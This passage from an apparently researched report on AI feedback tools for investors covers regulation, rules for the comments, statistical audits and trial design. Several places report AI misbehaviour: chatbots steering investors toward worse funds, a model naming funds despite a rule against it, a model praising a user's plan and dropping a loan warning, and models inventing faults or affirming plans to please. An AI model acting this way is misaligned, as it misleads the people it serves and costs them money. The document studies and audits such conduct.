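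The Act's ban on purposeful manipulation would probably not cover most steering, because the law allows ordinary persuasion, which produced most of the effect in Google DeepMind's experiment. It is even harder to apply the ban to a model that favours a fund by accident, although the Act covers the effect of a technique as well as its objective.

### What regulators tell investors

Regulators' warnings mostly concern general chatbots. In the survey the FCA published in August 2026, 44% of respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. More than a third thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output. The FCA tells investors to check the sources behind an answer, remember that AI cannot predict returns, and make the final decision themselves.

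In the same survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, but fewer people seem to know that they would have no formal route for recourse after advice from a general AI tool. EconoTimes reports that only 40% recognized this in a separate survey of 5,026 consumers. The FCA has asked the providers of these tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but has not set a deadline.

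ESMA and the American regulators have also warned investors not to rely solely on AI. Users of a broker's tool may need a different warning, because they could reasonably assume that a regulated firm has checked whether the tool's comments suit them, even when the firm designed it to give information rather than advice.

### How strict the boundary should be

Supporters of a strict boundary want someone to be answerable when a comment causes a loss. TISA, a British financial services trade body, warned that consumers could act on "unsuitable recommendations with no clear accountability, suitability assessment or route to redress", as mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools* reports. Another argument concerns competition, since AI platforms may influence consumers as much as regulated firms do without having the same obligations, as TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review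 into AI and retail financial services* points out. TISA's members include regulated firms, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but consumers who use unregulated AI tools do have less protection.

The case against requiring a full assessment for every useful comment is that most people don't get advice now. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million consumers in Britain, and it says individual advice is often expensive. If brokers had to do a full assessment each time, they would either charge for their comments or not offer them.

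A strict rule can also make feedback worse, because general comments are the safest for a broker to give. ExtendAI's users already complained that its comments were too general to act on. A customer who reads that a fund is concentrated may ask a general-purpose chatbot what to do. The chatbot may reply "sell half" without assessing suitability, and the customer would have no ombudsman to complain to. A rule that binds brokers but not chatbots would then have moved the customer to a less protected source.

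The objection is much stronger for some comments than for others. Telling a customer that 59% of a plan depends on three industries, and asking whether that is intended, is useful and does not recommend a trade, so regulators have little reason to require a full assessment. "Hold less of this fund" is a recommendation, and it could be wrong for someone whose pension or other savings the tool has no information about. Limited scope advice is a reasonable compromise. A British broker could make that recommendation after checking the facts relevant to the purchase, and the customer could complain to the ombudsman if it proved unsuitable.

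## Rules for the feedback and checks that they hold

A comment can be legal and still be wrong, useless or slanted, so the operator of a feedback tool needs rules beyond the law. Nobody has tested these eight rules as a set.

| Rule | Reason | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the investor's stated reasons and profile | People ignore comments that miss their point | Risks the investor never thought of get less attention | The model answers each sentence but misses a flaw in the whole plan |
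| Name no product the investor has not named | A single named alternative can steer people | Comments are harder to act on | The comment names a category that contains only one fund |
| Take every figure from a calculation | Models misread data and miscalculate | Someone has to maintain the fund data | The model attaches a correct figure to the wrong fund |
| Correct listed errors plainly | Neutral discussion can entrench an error | Errors missing from the list go uncorrected | The model "corrects" a true statement |
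| Give no praise without a reason | Investors read praise as confirmation | The tone is colder, which may put off beginners | The reason would fit any fund of that type |
| Allow "nothing to change" | Needless trades cost money | Some investors will feel they wrote for nothing | The model approves a bad plan to avoid criticizing it |
| Keep commercial terms out of the prompt | Even a mild instruction to promote changes what models recommend | The operator may lose income | The model still has preferences from its training |
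| Leave the final choice with the investor | The investor knows things the model does not | Some people will go ahead with bad plans | The model drops a warning when the investor objects |

The rule on praise should require a reason specific to the fund. ExtendAI called RE-05's clean-energy fund "a great choice for exposure to the clean energy sector", but that reason fits every clean-energy fund. "This fund charges 0.05% a year, the lowest fee of the five S&P 500 funds on this platform" would meet the rule, because it is a claim about one fund that could have been false.

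The reply format, as well as the rules, must allow the model to answer "nothing to change". ExtendAI's prompt required a suggestion in bold after the investor's text and a final paragraph on "strengths and concerns", so even an excellent plan would have received suggestions. One procedure in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in industrial uses of language models, goes further. It requires the model to find exactly three flaws in its own draft, because a model that is free to find none may return an empty critique. That worry is reasonable, but if an investor's plan has only one flaw, requiring three forces the model to invent two.

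A much larger project took the opposite approach. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on reviewers' drafts for ICLR, a large AI conference. It looked for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and the researchers designed it to add no ideas of its own. One of its five model calls removed nitpicking comments. Of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected for feedback, the system classified 2,692, or 12%, as needing none.

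Leaving the final choice with the investor takes more than a closing sentence in the reply. Replies from both ExtendAI and RecommendAI ended by telling investors that it was "up to you" how far to consider the feedback. People made the final choice themselves even in the experiments where chatbots steered them toward worse funds. Keeping the investor's own plan on the screen as the default, with no button that applies the model's suggestions, would probably help more.

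The same rule can lead a model to wrongly drop a warning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. After the model raises concerns, the user says they have done their research and only want help finding a good interest rate. The model then praises the user's research and suggests lenders. In a better reply, the model would accept that the decision belongs to the user but keep the warning about the loan, and help with the search only after examining the plan. A feedback tool could repeat the warning once, with the amount at stake, and then let the investor trade.

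### The case for naming funds

The rule against naming products is the hardest to defend to users. An investor who learns that a fund is expensive, but not which fund is cheaper, may well keep the expensive one. Some ExtendAI participants did not know what to do with its general comments, and others wanted new ideas. One said ExtendAI would have been more useful if it were "less stuck in my way of doing things", and another wished for "a fresher input"; both preferred RecommendAI.

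However, comments can be specific without naming a product. In the ICLR experiment, 26.6% of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, although the system offered no new ideas. Each comment described what was wrong with a particular sentence. Unlike these reviewers, who are experts and know how to fix a vague sentence, a beginner may not know how to fix a portfolio. Still, much of ExtendAI's vagueness came from missing figures, which a tool can supply without naming another fund.

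When investors want to know what else they could buy, a reasonable compromise is to let them set a criterion, such as "global share funds that charge less than 0.20% a year". Ordinary code then lists every fund that meets it, with the same facts about each. The model does not choose, rank or describe the funds.

Listing products alphabetically gives one company an advantage by putting it first for every customer. A new random order for each customer spreads that advantage evenly, and sorting by fee is also fair if the screen shows that the list is sorted that way. The model should not do the sorting, because a product's position in the input can affect how a model ranks it. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models ranked products, mostly skincare. Position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in the rankings, compared with 82.4% for price, ratings and reviews together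 and 1.2% for the brand name.

The criterion used to select funds for a list can still steer investors. If the model suggests looking only at funds larger than $10 billion, the biggest companies benefit. The model can explain what a criterion means, but the investor should set the threshold. A list with only one fund is also in effect a recommendation, so the tool should then show a note that other companies sell similar funds elsewhere. The operator would need legal advice on whether such a list counts as a recommendation under the law. No published experiment appears to have compared this arrangement with comments alone.

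### Why an instruction is not enough

ExtendAI seems to be a clear example of a model breaking a rule. In the preliminary study, Reicherts and colleagues revised the prompt to tell the model not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally did so anyway. They don't report how often.

Yet the instructions for ExtendAI printed in the paper's Appendix B.2 do not ban the model from naming a fund that the investor has not mentioned. They limit the advice to ETFs and ask the model to phrase its overall feedback as "things to consider". The researchers may have dropped the ban from the final version, or they may have thought that "things to consider" was enough. The appendix may also differ from the prompt they used.

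The example is therefore weak evidence that models disobey a clear ban. It is better evidence that a team's description of its rules can differ from its prompt. An operator should keep every version of the prompt and be able to point to the sentence that expresses each rule.

Better evidence on the limits of instructions comes from Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*. They asked seven models for investment recommendations in many invented situations, extracted the products from the replies, and measured how unevenly the models distributed the money. Their measure, the Gini index, is 0 if every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one of many products receives nearly everything. With n products, ordered from the smallest amount x₁ to the largest xₙ, it is

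G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The index averaged 0.93 across models and types of investment. Qwen-Plus, for example, put almost 32% of the money for shares into Apple. Telling the models "You are a fair recommender system" lowered the index by an average of 0.01. An instruction to treat all groups fairly lowered it by 0.13 and 0.17 for two models, but did little or nothing for most of the others.

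The study tested older models. A high index is also not always a fault, since a model that put almost all the money into the cheapest global fund, and small amounts into many others, would score close to 1. The index also depends on the number of products a model mentions, because its maximum for n products is (n − 1)/n. Gemini 1.5 Flash recommended only 12 different mutual funds, so its index for mutual funds could not exceed 0.92. The study is more useful for its method of extracting and counting products, and for its finding that general appeals to fairness change little, than for its scores.

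Leaving commercial terms out of the prompt doesn't make a model neutral either. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 kinds of product in the autumn of 2026, without mentioning sponsors. The most common answer was Chase when he asked for the name of a bank, but Ally Bank when he asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The two answers differed for 26 of the 42 kinds of product, and the models largely agreed on which product to recommend.

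Parikh then examined three open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The preference for the picked brand grew by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage where a model learns which of two answers is better. The training data for that stage contained almost no comparisons of those brands. An operator could therefore read the whole prompt and search the training data without finding the preference. The questions were short and included nothing about the user, so the preferences may be weaker when the model responds to a full rationale.

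The operator can enforce some rules with code that checks each reply before the investor sees it. Thakkar and colleagues ran four automatic tests on AI feedback to reviewers, checking, for instance, that a comment was constructive and did more than repeat the reviewer's words. If a reply failed, the system generated a new one, and if that also failed, the reviewer received no feedback. This happened with 829 reviews.

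An investment tool could handle fund names in the same way. Code would compare every fund, ticker and company in the reply with those in the investor's rationale and holdings. If it found a new one, the model would try again, and after a second failure the investor would see only the calculated figures. If the model named a new fund in 2% of its replies and the code caught 90% of those, new names would reach investors in about 0.2% of cases. The code would miss a description such as "the largest company's cheapest index fund", so people would still have to read a sample of replies.

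### Counting replies that name a new fund

Published audits mostly test models that choose or recommend products. The four proposed checks below adapt those audits to models that comment on an investor's reasons. Nobody appears to have carried out the checks in this form.

The simplest check is to count how often the model names a product the investor has not mentioned. One reply proves little, because the same prompt can produce different replies. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) therefore estimates the probability that a model recommends a brand from the share of repeated replies that include it. The operator can estimate the probability that a reply breaks a rule in the same way, with the automatic filter off to test the model and on to test the whole tool.

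Suppose the model names no new product in 300 replies. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of replies. If one reply in the 300 had named a new product, the limit would be about 1.6%.

A failure rate just under 1% may still be too high. With 100,000 customers, nearly 1,000 could receive a forbidden product name. The operator would need to check about 3,000 replies and find no failures to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

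The calculation assumes that the 300 rationales resemble those of real customers. Sending one rationale 300 times would test only that rationale. The sample should also include people who ask, "What should I buy instead?", since they are the most likely to be given the name of an investment. The operator should report their results separately, because a low overall average could hide a high rate among them.

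The count also depends on how well the code recognizes names. In three samples that Parikh checked by hand, his rules for identifying the brand a model had picked agreed with a human reader on 87% to 97% of replies. If the code recognizes only 90% of new fund names and finds none in 300 replies, the upper limit is about 1.1% instead of 1%.

### Swapping two equivalent funds

The operator can test whether the model is harsher on one company's funds by submitting the same rationale twice and changing only the name of the fund. In a similar test, Chu and Hou gave the models ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In a head-to-head comparison, however, an invented brand needed a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars to win half the time.

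This probably overstates how much names matter in feedback, because a model that has to pick one of ten identical products must break the tie somehow, while a model commenting on a plan can treat two funds alike. But funds that follow the same index at the same price differ in little except their names, so names could still affect feedback on them.

For the check, the operator would choose two such funds from different companies and write 100 rationales. The model would comment on each rationale once with fund A and once with fund B. Someone who cannot see the names would then record whether each comment contains a warning about the fund. The results might look like this:

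| Result for each pair of comments | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Warning about both funds | 60 |
| Warning about neither fund | 20 |
| Warning about fund A only | 15 |
| Warning about fund B only | 5 |

The 80 pairs in which the model treated the funds alike don't show which fund it favours. If it favoured neither, the other 20 should split roughly evenly. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A split this uneven is a good reason to investigate, and to repeat the test with new rationales before drawing a firm conclusion.

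The operator should also submit some rationales twice, unchanged, as Bakshi and colleagues did in their audit of risk answers. If the warnings also differ in 20 of 100 unchanged pairs, the model is just inconsistent. Differences that favour one company indicate bias.

Detecting a weaker bias takes more pairs. If the true split is 60 to 40, the operator needs about 194 pairs that differ for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 20 of every 100 pairs differ, that means about 970 rationales and 1,940 replies. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for 47,264 short replies, and at that rate the check would cost $4. The ICLR system cost about 50 cents per review because it sent a whole paper through several model calls, and at that rate the check would cost $970. Checking feedback on a portfolio would probably cost between these two amounts, which is too little to justify skipping the check.

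If the check reveals a bias, the operator can use code to replace the fund names with "Fund 1" and "Fund 2" before the model reads the rationale, then restore them in the reply. The model might still recognize a fund from its holdings, and hiding the names would not work if the investor's reason concerns the company itself. The operator can run the swap again to see whether the change helped.

### Submitting errors alongside correct statements

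A tool that corrects errors can miss some of them or "correct" something true. To test GPT-4o's own judgment, Ross and colleagues paired each misconception with a correct statement on the same topic. A consistent model would agree with the correct statement about as strongly as it disagreed with the misconception, but GPT-4o often did not.

For a feedback tool, the statements should appear inside a rationale, since a model may recognize an error in a quiz but fail to flag it in an investor's plan. *RPCBench* (2026) measures something similar: whether models point out a false assumption in a request for a recommendation without being asked to look for one. Models flagged a problem in 49.45% of the flawed requests and in 0.55% of the matching sound ones.

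Both rates matter because most reasons investors write probably contain no listed error. For example, we can compare two tools on 1,000 reasons, 50 of which contain a listed error. One tool performs like the models in *RPCBench*, and the other catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

| | Catches 49.45%, false alarms 0.55% | Catches 90%, false alarms 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 25 | 45 |
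| True statements "corrected", out of 950 | 5 | 48 |
| Share of corrections that are right | 83% | 48% |

The second tool would look much better in a test that contained only errors, but more than half of its corrections would be wrong. An operator should not accept that error rate, because a persuasive model may be able to talk people out of true beliefs.

A useful first test would include fifty versions of the misconceptions and fifty of the correct statements. If the model corrects 45 of the 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true correction rate is about 78% to 97%. If it "corrects" none of the 50 true statements, its false alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which in the example would mean more false corrections than real ones. The operator therefore needs several hundred true statements to rule out a serious problem. Each should be worded differently, because repeating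 ten sentences shows only how the model handles those ten.

### Submitting a sound plan

The last check is whether the model invents faults in a plan that has none. Research on code review suggests this is a real danger. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the requirements. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain and fix any problem, it rejected 73% of them, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to zero.

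The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 26% to 36% on the same tasks, and newer models may do better. But a feedback tool's instructions resemble the longer prompt, because they include requests for explanations and improvements. Prompting may also explain the much lower false alarm rate in *RPCBench*, where nobody had asked the models to look for faults.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of cases, the reason was a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often with no example to check. In 14%, it was a requirement that was not in the task. A feedback model could make similar mistakes, such as calling a portfolio "unbalanced" without giving a figure, or faulting a plan for lacking gold when the investor never asked for any.

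To check the model, the operator would have several specialists independently review a set of simple plans, and would keep only the plans that all of them would leave unchanged. One such plan might put a cautious investor's ten-year savings into a low-cost global share fund and a low-cost bond fund. Each sound plan would have a copy with one deliberate fault, such as 60% of the money in a single industry. The model should suggest no changes to the sound plan and find the fault in the copy.

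If the AI suggests an unnecessary change to 8 of 100 sound plans, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 15%. The people scoring the replies need to separate invented faults from harmless facts. "More than half of this fund is in American companies" may be true and useful, but adding "so you should reduce it" would count as an invented fault if the specialists had approved the amount.

Changes that improve results on the faulty plans can worsen results on the sound ones. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models on flawed inputs that include images, reports that models which catch more errors can also raise more false alarms. Some ExtendAI participants found its tone too positive, and Reicherts and colleagues suggest prompting the model to be more critical. An operator should rerun all four checks after making that change and whenever the underlying model changes.

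## Testing whether portfolios changed and improved

Testing whether feedback improves portfolios requires an experiment that records what investors hold before and after receiving it and compares them with similar people who had no help. Checking the model's replies is not enough. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment for feedback on an investor's written reasons. The most careful measurement so far comes from a study of AI recommendations to Korean pension savers, in which about 37% of the difference between two AI-generated portfolios carried through to the savers' final choices. The recommendations changed how much risk the savers took, but the researchers detected no effect on expected return relative to risk.

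### How much of a recommendation reaches the portfolio

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. A simulation of each person's portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20), so both return and risk mattered.

After choosing their portfolios, participants saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their own. One, produced by GPT-4 Turbo, was aggressive, with 30% in one of the riskiest products, and the other, produced by GPT-4o, was conservative, with 40% in the two safest. Participants knew an AI had made the recommendation, but not which model.

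To measure the influence of the advice, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. If p is the list of a participant's eleven weights, and C and A are the two recommended lists, the position is

a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists product by product and adding up the results. A half-and-half mix of the two recommendations scores 0.5, and an equal split across all eleven products scores 0.30. Putting everything into the safest product scores −0.44, because the line continues beyond both recommendations.

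Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where people started. It would be 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it. The result was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.43. The same calculation works for single features of a portfolio:

| Feature | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Difference it caused in final portfolios | Pass-through |
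|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 (not significant) | None detected |

After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of people revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward it. On average, they made about half of the suggested adjustment, along with other changes the AI had not suggested.

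Half of the participants also read a short AI-written explanation of the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anywhere from a 4-point reduction to a 22-point increase, so explanations may still matter.

This evidence concerns recommendations, each of which gave an exact weight for every product. Feedback sets no such target, so portfolios can't be measured against one. A researcher could instead write two sets of comments on the same rationale, one stressing possible losses and the other slow growth, and assign them to investors at random. The difference in volatility between the two groups' final portfolios would show how strongly the comments influenced risk, although it would be measured in percentage points, not as a proportion.

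### What the pension experiment leaves open

Everyone in the experiment received a recommendation, so random assignment shows that the two recommendations had different effects, but not how either compares with a second look at the products without advice. Some of the 81% who revised their portfolios would probably have done so anyway. Portfolios moved 0.11 closer to the recommendation participants had seen, on the researchers' distance scale, but they also moved about 0.03 closer to the one participants had not seen.

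The missing comparison group matters even more for judging improvement. Participants whose first portfolios had a below-median Sharpe ratio raised it by 0.079 on average, while the others' fell by 0.038. Unusually poor or good first results tend to be followed by more average ones, with or without advice, so Choi and colleagues decline to call the pattern a benefit of the AI. An operator could still present the 0.079 gain, misleadingly, as proof that AI helps the investors who need it most.

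Sharpe ratios did not differ, but the expected difference was only about 0.03 even at 37% pass-through, because the two recommendations had similar ratios to begin with. Comparing the recommendations with each other also could not show whether both were better or worse than no advice.

The Sharpe ratios depend on how correlated the products are assumed to be. The product menu gave no correlations, so the researchers treated the eleven products as uncorrelated. When they instead assumed a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the small average gain in the Sharpe ratio disappeared, and the recommendation that had the lower ratio now had the higher one. Real funds that hold shares often have correlations much higher than 0.2.

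### Advice from a bank and advice about a donation

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on customers of a large German savings bank. Research assistants approached people in two branches and, for each of ten personal loans, gave them €100 to invest or keep. Customers decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. About one in seven won a lottery that paid out the result of one of their decisions.

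The advice came from a model that predicts defaults, not a language model. Some customers saw the model's advice, while others saw advice from a banker who had consulted the model and then decided what to recommend. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. On the four loans where the banker and the model gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it when it came from the banker and 68% when it came from the model. A third group, which did not know that the banker had used AI, followed the banker's advice about as often as the group that knew.

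Naming a different source therefore changes how closely people follow the same advice. A trial that labels its feedback "from our advisers" and its recommendations "from AI" would partly measure the effect of the labels.

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker's advice ended with 45% higher payoffs. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives near-total losses very heavy weight, so the gain in average euros may have been much smaller. All the customers chose among the same ten loans, and the advice happened to be right for seven of them. With worse advice, the customers who followed it more closely would have done worse. The experiment also had no group without advice.

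In a donation experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recruited people who could win £97 and had to decide how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, they talked to ChatGPT-5.5, talked to another participant or received no advice. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers, so about 423 people made a donation decision.

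Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results are compatible with the AI having changed donations by anything from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase. Averages also don't show whether some people gave more and others gave less.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, and said it had changed their minds somewhat more. The effect was probably small partly because the AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked directly how to split the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in 20 of 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested giving £37 on average. Testing a feedback model on prompts written by its developers may therefore be a poor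 way to predict how it responds to real investors.

Investment feedback has more to correct, because a portfolio can contain plain mistakes, while a donation is a matter of preference. The result is still a reason not to assume that a conversation people find convincing has changed what they do.

### Choosing what to measure

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, compared financial education with and without practice and feedback. The usual measures (test scores and the direction in which behaviour changed) made the two versions look equally good, but only the version with practice and feedback reduced people's average bias.

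Suppose two investors should each hold 60% of their portfolios in stocks, but one holds 40% and the other 80%. Feedback that adds 20 points to both leaves them at 60% and 100%. This raises the average holding by 20 points, but the average distance from the right share is still 20 points. Feedback that moves each investor 10 points toward 60% halves that distance without changing the average holding. A researcher who looked only at average holdings would wrongly prefer the first kind of feedback.

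The main candidates for a trial of feedback have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Whether holdings rise and fall together | Counting funds or countries ignores correlation | Supporting measure |
| Sharpe ratio | Expected return for the risk taken | Ignores whether the amount of risk suits the investor | Supporting measure, under several assumptions |
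| Dominated choices | Money in products certain to return less than an alternative | Covers only one kind of mistake | Second main measure |
| Fit with the profile | Whether the portfolio suits the person | Specialists may disagree about what fits | Main measure |
| Realised return | What the investor earned | Mostly luck over short periods | Long trials only |
| Confidence | How the investor feels about the choice | Can rise when the choice is no better | Only alongside a measure of accuracy |

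Dividing a portfolio's volatility by the average volatility of its funds, weighted by size, measures diversification better than counting countries. For five equal funds with a volatility of 20% each, the ratio is 0.45 if they are uncorrelated and 0.87 if every pair has a correlation of 0.7, even though the number of funds is the same.

The Sharpe ratio doesn't measure whether a portfolio is too risky for a cautious investor. A fund with an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 16% has a ratio of 0.25 when safe debt pays 3%. If an investor puts half the money into the fund and half into safe debt, the expected return falls to 5% and the volatility to 8%, but the ratio is still (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. The two portfolios are very different for someone who needs the money next year. In the pension experiment, the aggressive recommendation raised volatility without a detectable change in the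 ratio. The higher volatility could still have helped some savers and hurt others.

Luck affects realised returns too much for them to be a good measure of whether feedback improved a portfolio. Suppose feedback improves returns by 0.5 percentage points a year, and the gap between portfolios with and without feedback varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A researcher would need about (2.8 × 5 / 0.5)² = 784 years of results for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Adding participants helps only a little, because the same market movements affect them all. Yang and colleagues could use realised payoffs because the loans were old and their outcomes were already known, but their study had only ten loans.

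Checking for dominated choices avoids both problems because it requires no forecast. But a portfolio with no dominated funds can still have 60% of its money in one industry.

How well a portfolio fits the investor's profile is the measure closest to the purpose of feedback. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found a practical way to score this fit in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. Their 64 participants each played an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wants steady income from established companies. A financial expert had already scored each stock from 0 to 3 by how many of that investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared each participant's ranking of the stocks with the expert's.

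A trial of feedback could use the same method for whole portfolios, but the profile would have to include more than preferences. Ross and Lo point out that suitability depends on capacity for risk as well as willingness to take it. An all-share portfolio should get a low score for someone who enjoys risk but has no savings outside the account.

Researchers can also judge portfolios against an economic model. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated a simulated person's best choices over a lifetime and compared them with the choices AI advice would lead to. They used the same sequence of good and bad luck for both, so luck could not explain the differences. But their model has only two investments, a safe bond and a diversified stock index, so it could not distinguish a global fund from a fund of battery companies.

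### Why confidence misleads

In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their own first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3% were right. These overconfident participants changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of that change was toward the AI's recommendation. Participants reported this belief after their final decision, so some may have been justifying that decision.

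Using an AI can itself make people more confident in their own ability. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) asked 264 accounting students to answer questions about two companies' earnings. Some typed questions to a chatbot, some read the same information from the chatbot as fixed text, and the rest had no AI. Afterward they rated from 1 to 11 how well they could do such work without help, and took a ten-question quiz about the companies.

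The students who had chatted rated their ability at 6.7 on average, compared with 6.2 for those who had read the fixed text and 6.1 for those without AI. But they scored only 6.1 on the quiz, while those who had read the fixed text scored 6.7. Chatting seems to have made students feel more capable than reading the fixed text did, even though they learned less. The difference in self-ratings between the two AI groups is weak evidence, since it is significant only in a one-sided test, but the evidence for the difference in quiz scores is stronger. In a later experiment, higher self-ratings after a complex task also made people more willing to invest.

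Feedback on a rationale could have a similar effect. Because the model's analysis is attached to the investor's own text, the investor may remember the model's insights as their own.

Trust and satisfaction are not reliable measures of improvement either. Takayanagi and colleagues gave two versions of their adviser different personalities. Participants were more satisfied with the extroverted version and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice.

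Investors can become more confident even when their portfolios may not have improved. In the experiment by Reicherts and colleagues, which compared ExtendAI with RecommendAI, 13 of the 21 participants felt confident in their decisions before they had any AI. RecommendAI raised that number to 18, without clear evidence of better portfolios.

Confidence is a useful measure when researchers compare it with accuracy. A trial could ask participants how likely it is that they chose the cheaper of two equivalent funds. If they say 80% on average and 64% are right, they are overconfident by 16 points. Feedback that narrows this gap has done some good, even if confidence falls.

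### A trial with four groups

The trial that is missing would have every participant choose a first portfolio before knowing which group they are in. The researchers would then assign people at random:

| Group | What participants do before their final choice |
|---|---|
| No help | Look at the funds again |
| Writing only | Write down the reasons for each planned trade |
| Writing with feedback | Write down the reasons, then read the model's comments |
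| Recommendation | Read a portfolio proposed by the same model |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of writing, including the extra time it takes. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of the comments, which no experiment has measured. Comparing the third and fourth repeats the comparison between ExtendAI and RecommendAI from a recorded starting point, but tests the recommendation only on people who already have a plan.

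Both AI groups should get the same model, fund data and label on the advice. The menu should contain several funds in each category, including some that follow the same index at different fees, so that participants can make dominated choices. Participants should invest for assigned profiles that call for different portfolios, such as a 28-year-old saving for retirement and a couple buying a house in two years. Feedback that pushes everyone toward shares would then help the retirement saver but harm the couple.

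Specialists should fix the scoring rules for each profile before the trial starts. A bonus tied to the score would give participants a reason to take care, without rewarding luck. The researchers should also publish their main outcome measure and planned comparisons in advance, as Choi and colleagues did with their analysis plans.

The analysis should include people who quit partway, as some do in writing tasks. The trial records everyone's first portfolio, so the researchers can count anyone who quits as having kept that portfolio.

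### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect and on how much people vary. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that four out of five such trials would detect the difference if it exists.

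ExtendAI's advantage over RecommendAI was 0.67 countries, and combining the two standard deviations gives about 5.16. The result is

n = 2 × 7.84 × 26.6 / 0.449 ≈ 930.

Four groups would need about 3,720 people, compared with the 21 in the original experiment. Other assumptions give different numbers:

| Assumption | Per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 countries | 930 | 3,720 |
| Same gap, with a better adjustment for first portfolios | 740 | 2,960 |
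| Same gap, with a stricter significance level for three main comparisons | 1,240 | 4,960 |
| Gap half as large | 3,720 | 14,880 |

The second row follows the pension experiment, where adjusting for each person's starting position instead of subtracting it reduced the standard error from 0.037 to 0.033. Getting the same reduction by enlarging the sample would have required about a quarter more participants.

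These numbers are rough because the standard deviation comes from only 21 people. The numbers actually needed could easily be a third lower or more than half higher. They are also based on the gap between feedback and recommendations. Nobody has estimated the gap between writing with feedback and writing alone, which may be smaller because both groups do the same writing. A pilot with about 100 people per group would give a better estimate of the standard deviation before anyone pays for the full trial.

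A difference of 0.67 countries would hardly matter to an investor, so the trial should not be designed to detect it. A target of 930 people per group is still sensible because it would reveal more important effects. In the experiment with two index funds, about 36% of people without advice chose the dominated one. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 30%.

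Paying 3,720 people the €30 that ExtendAI's participants received would cost about €112,000, though a shorter online session could cost much less. Finding enough suitable people may be harder than funding the trial. The ExtendAI team had to recruit through its own contacts, and a research team is unlikely to have thousands of investors among its contacts. The trial could accept beginners, who are an important audience for such tools, and analyse experienced investors separately.

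A broker could also run the trial with its own customers and real money. After six months, it could check whether they still held the revised portfolio, how often they had traded since, and whether they were still writing proper reasons or had begun pasting the same sentence each time. Because the broker would have an interest in the result, independent researchers should hold the data and do the analysis.
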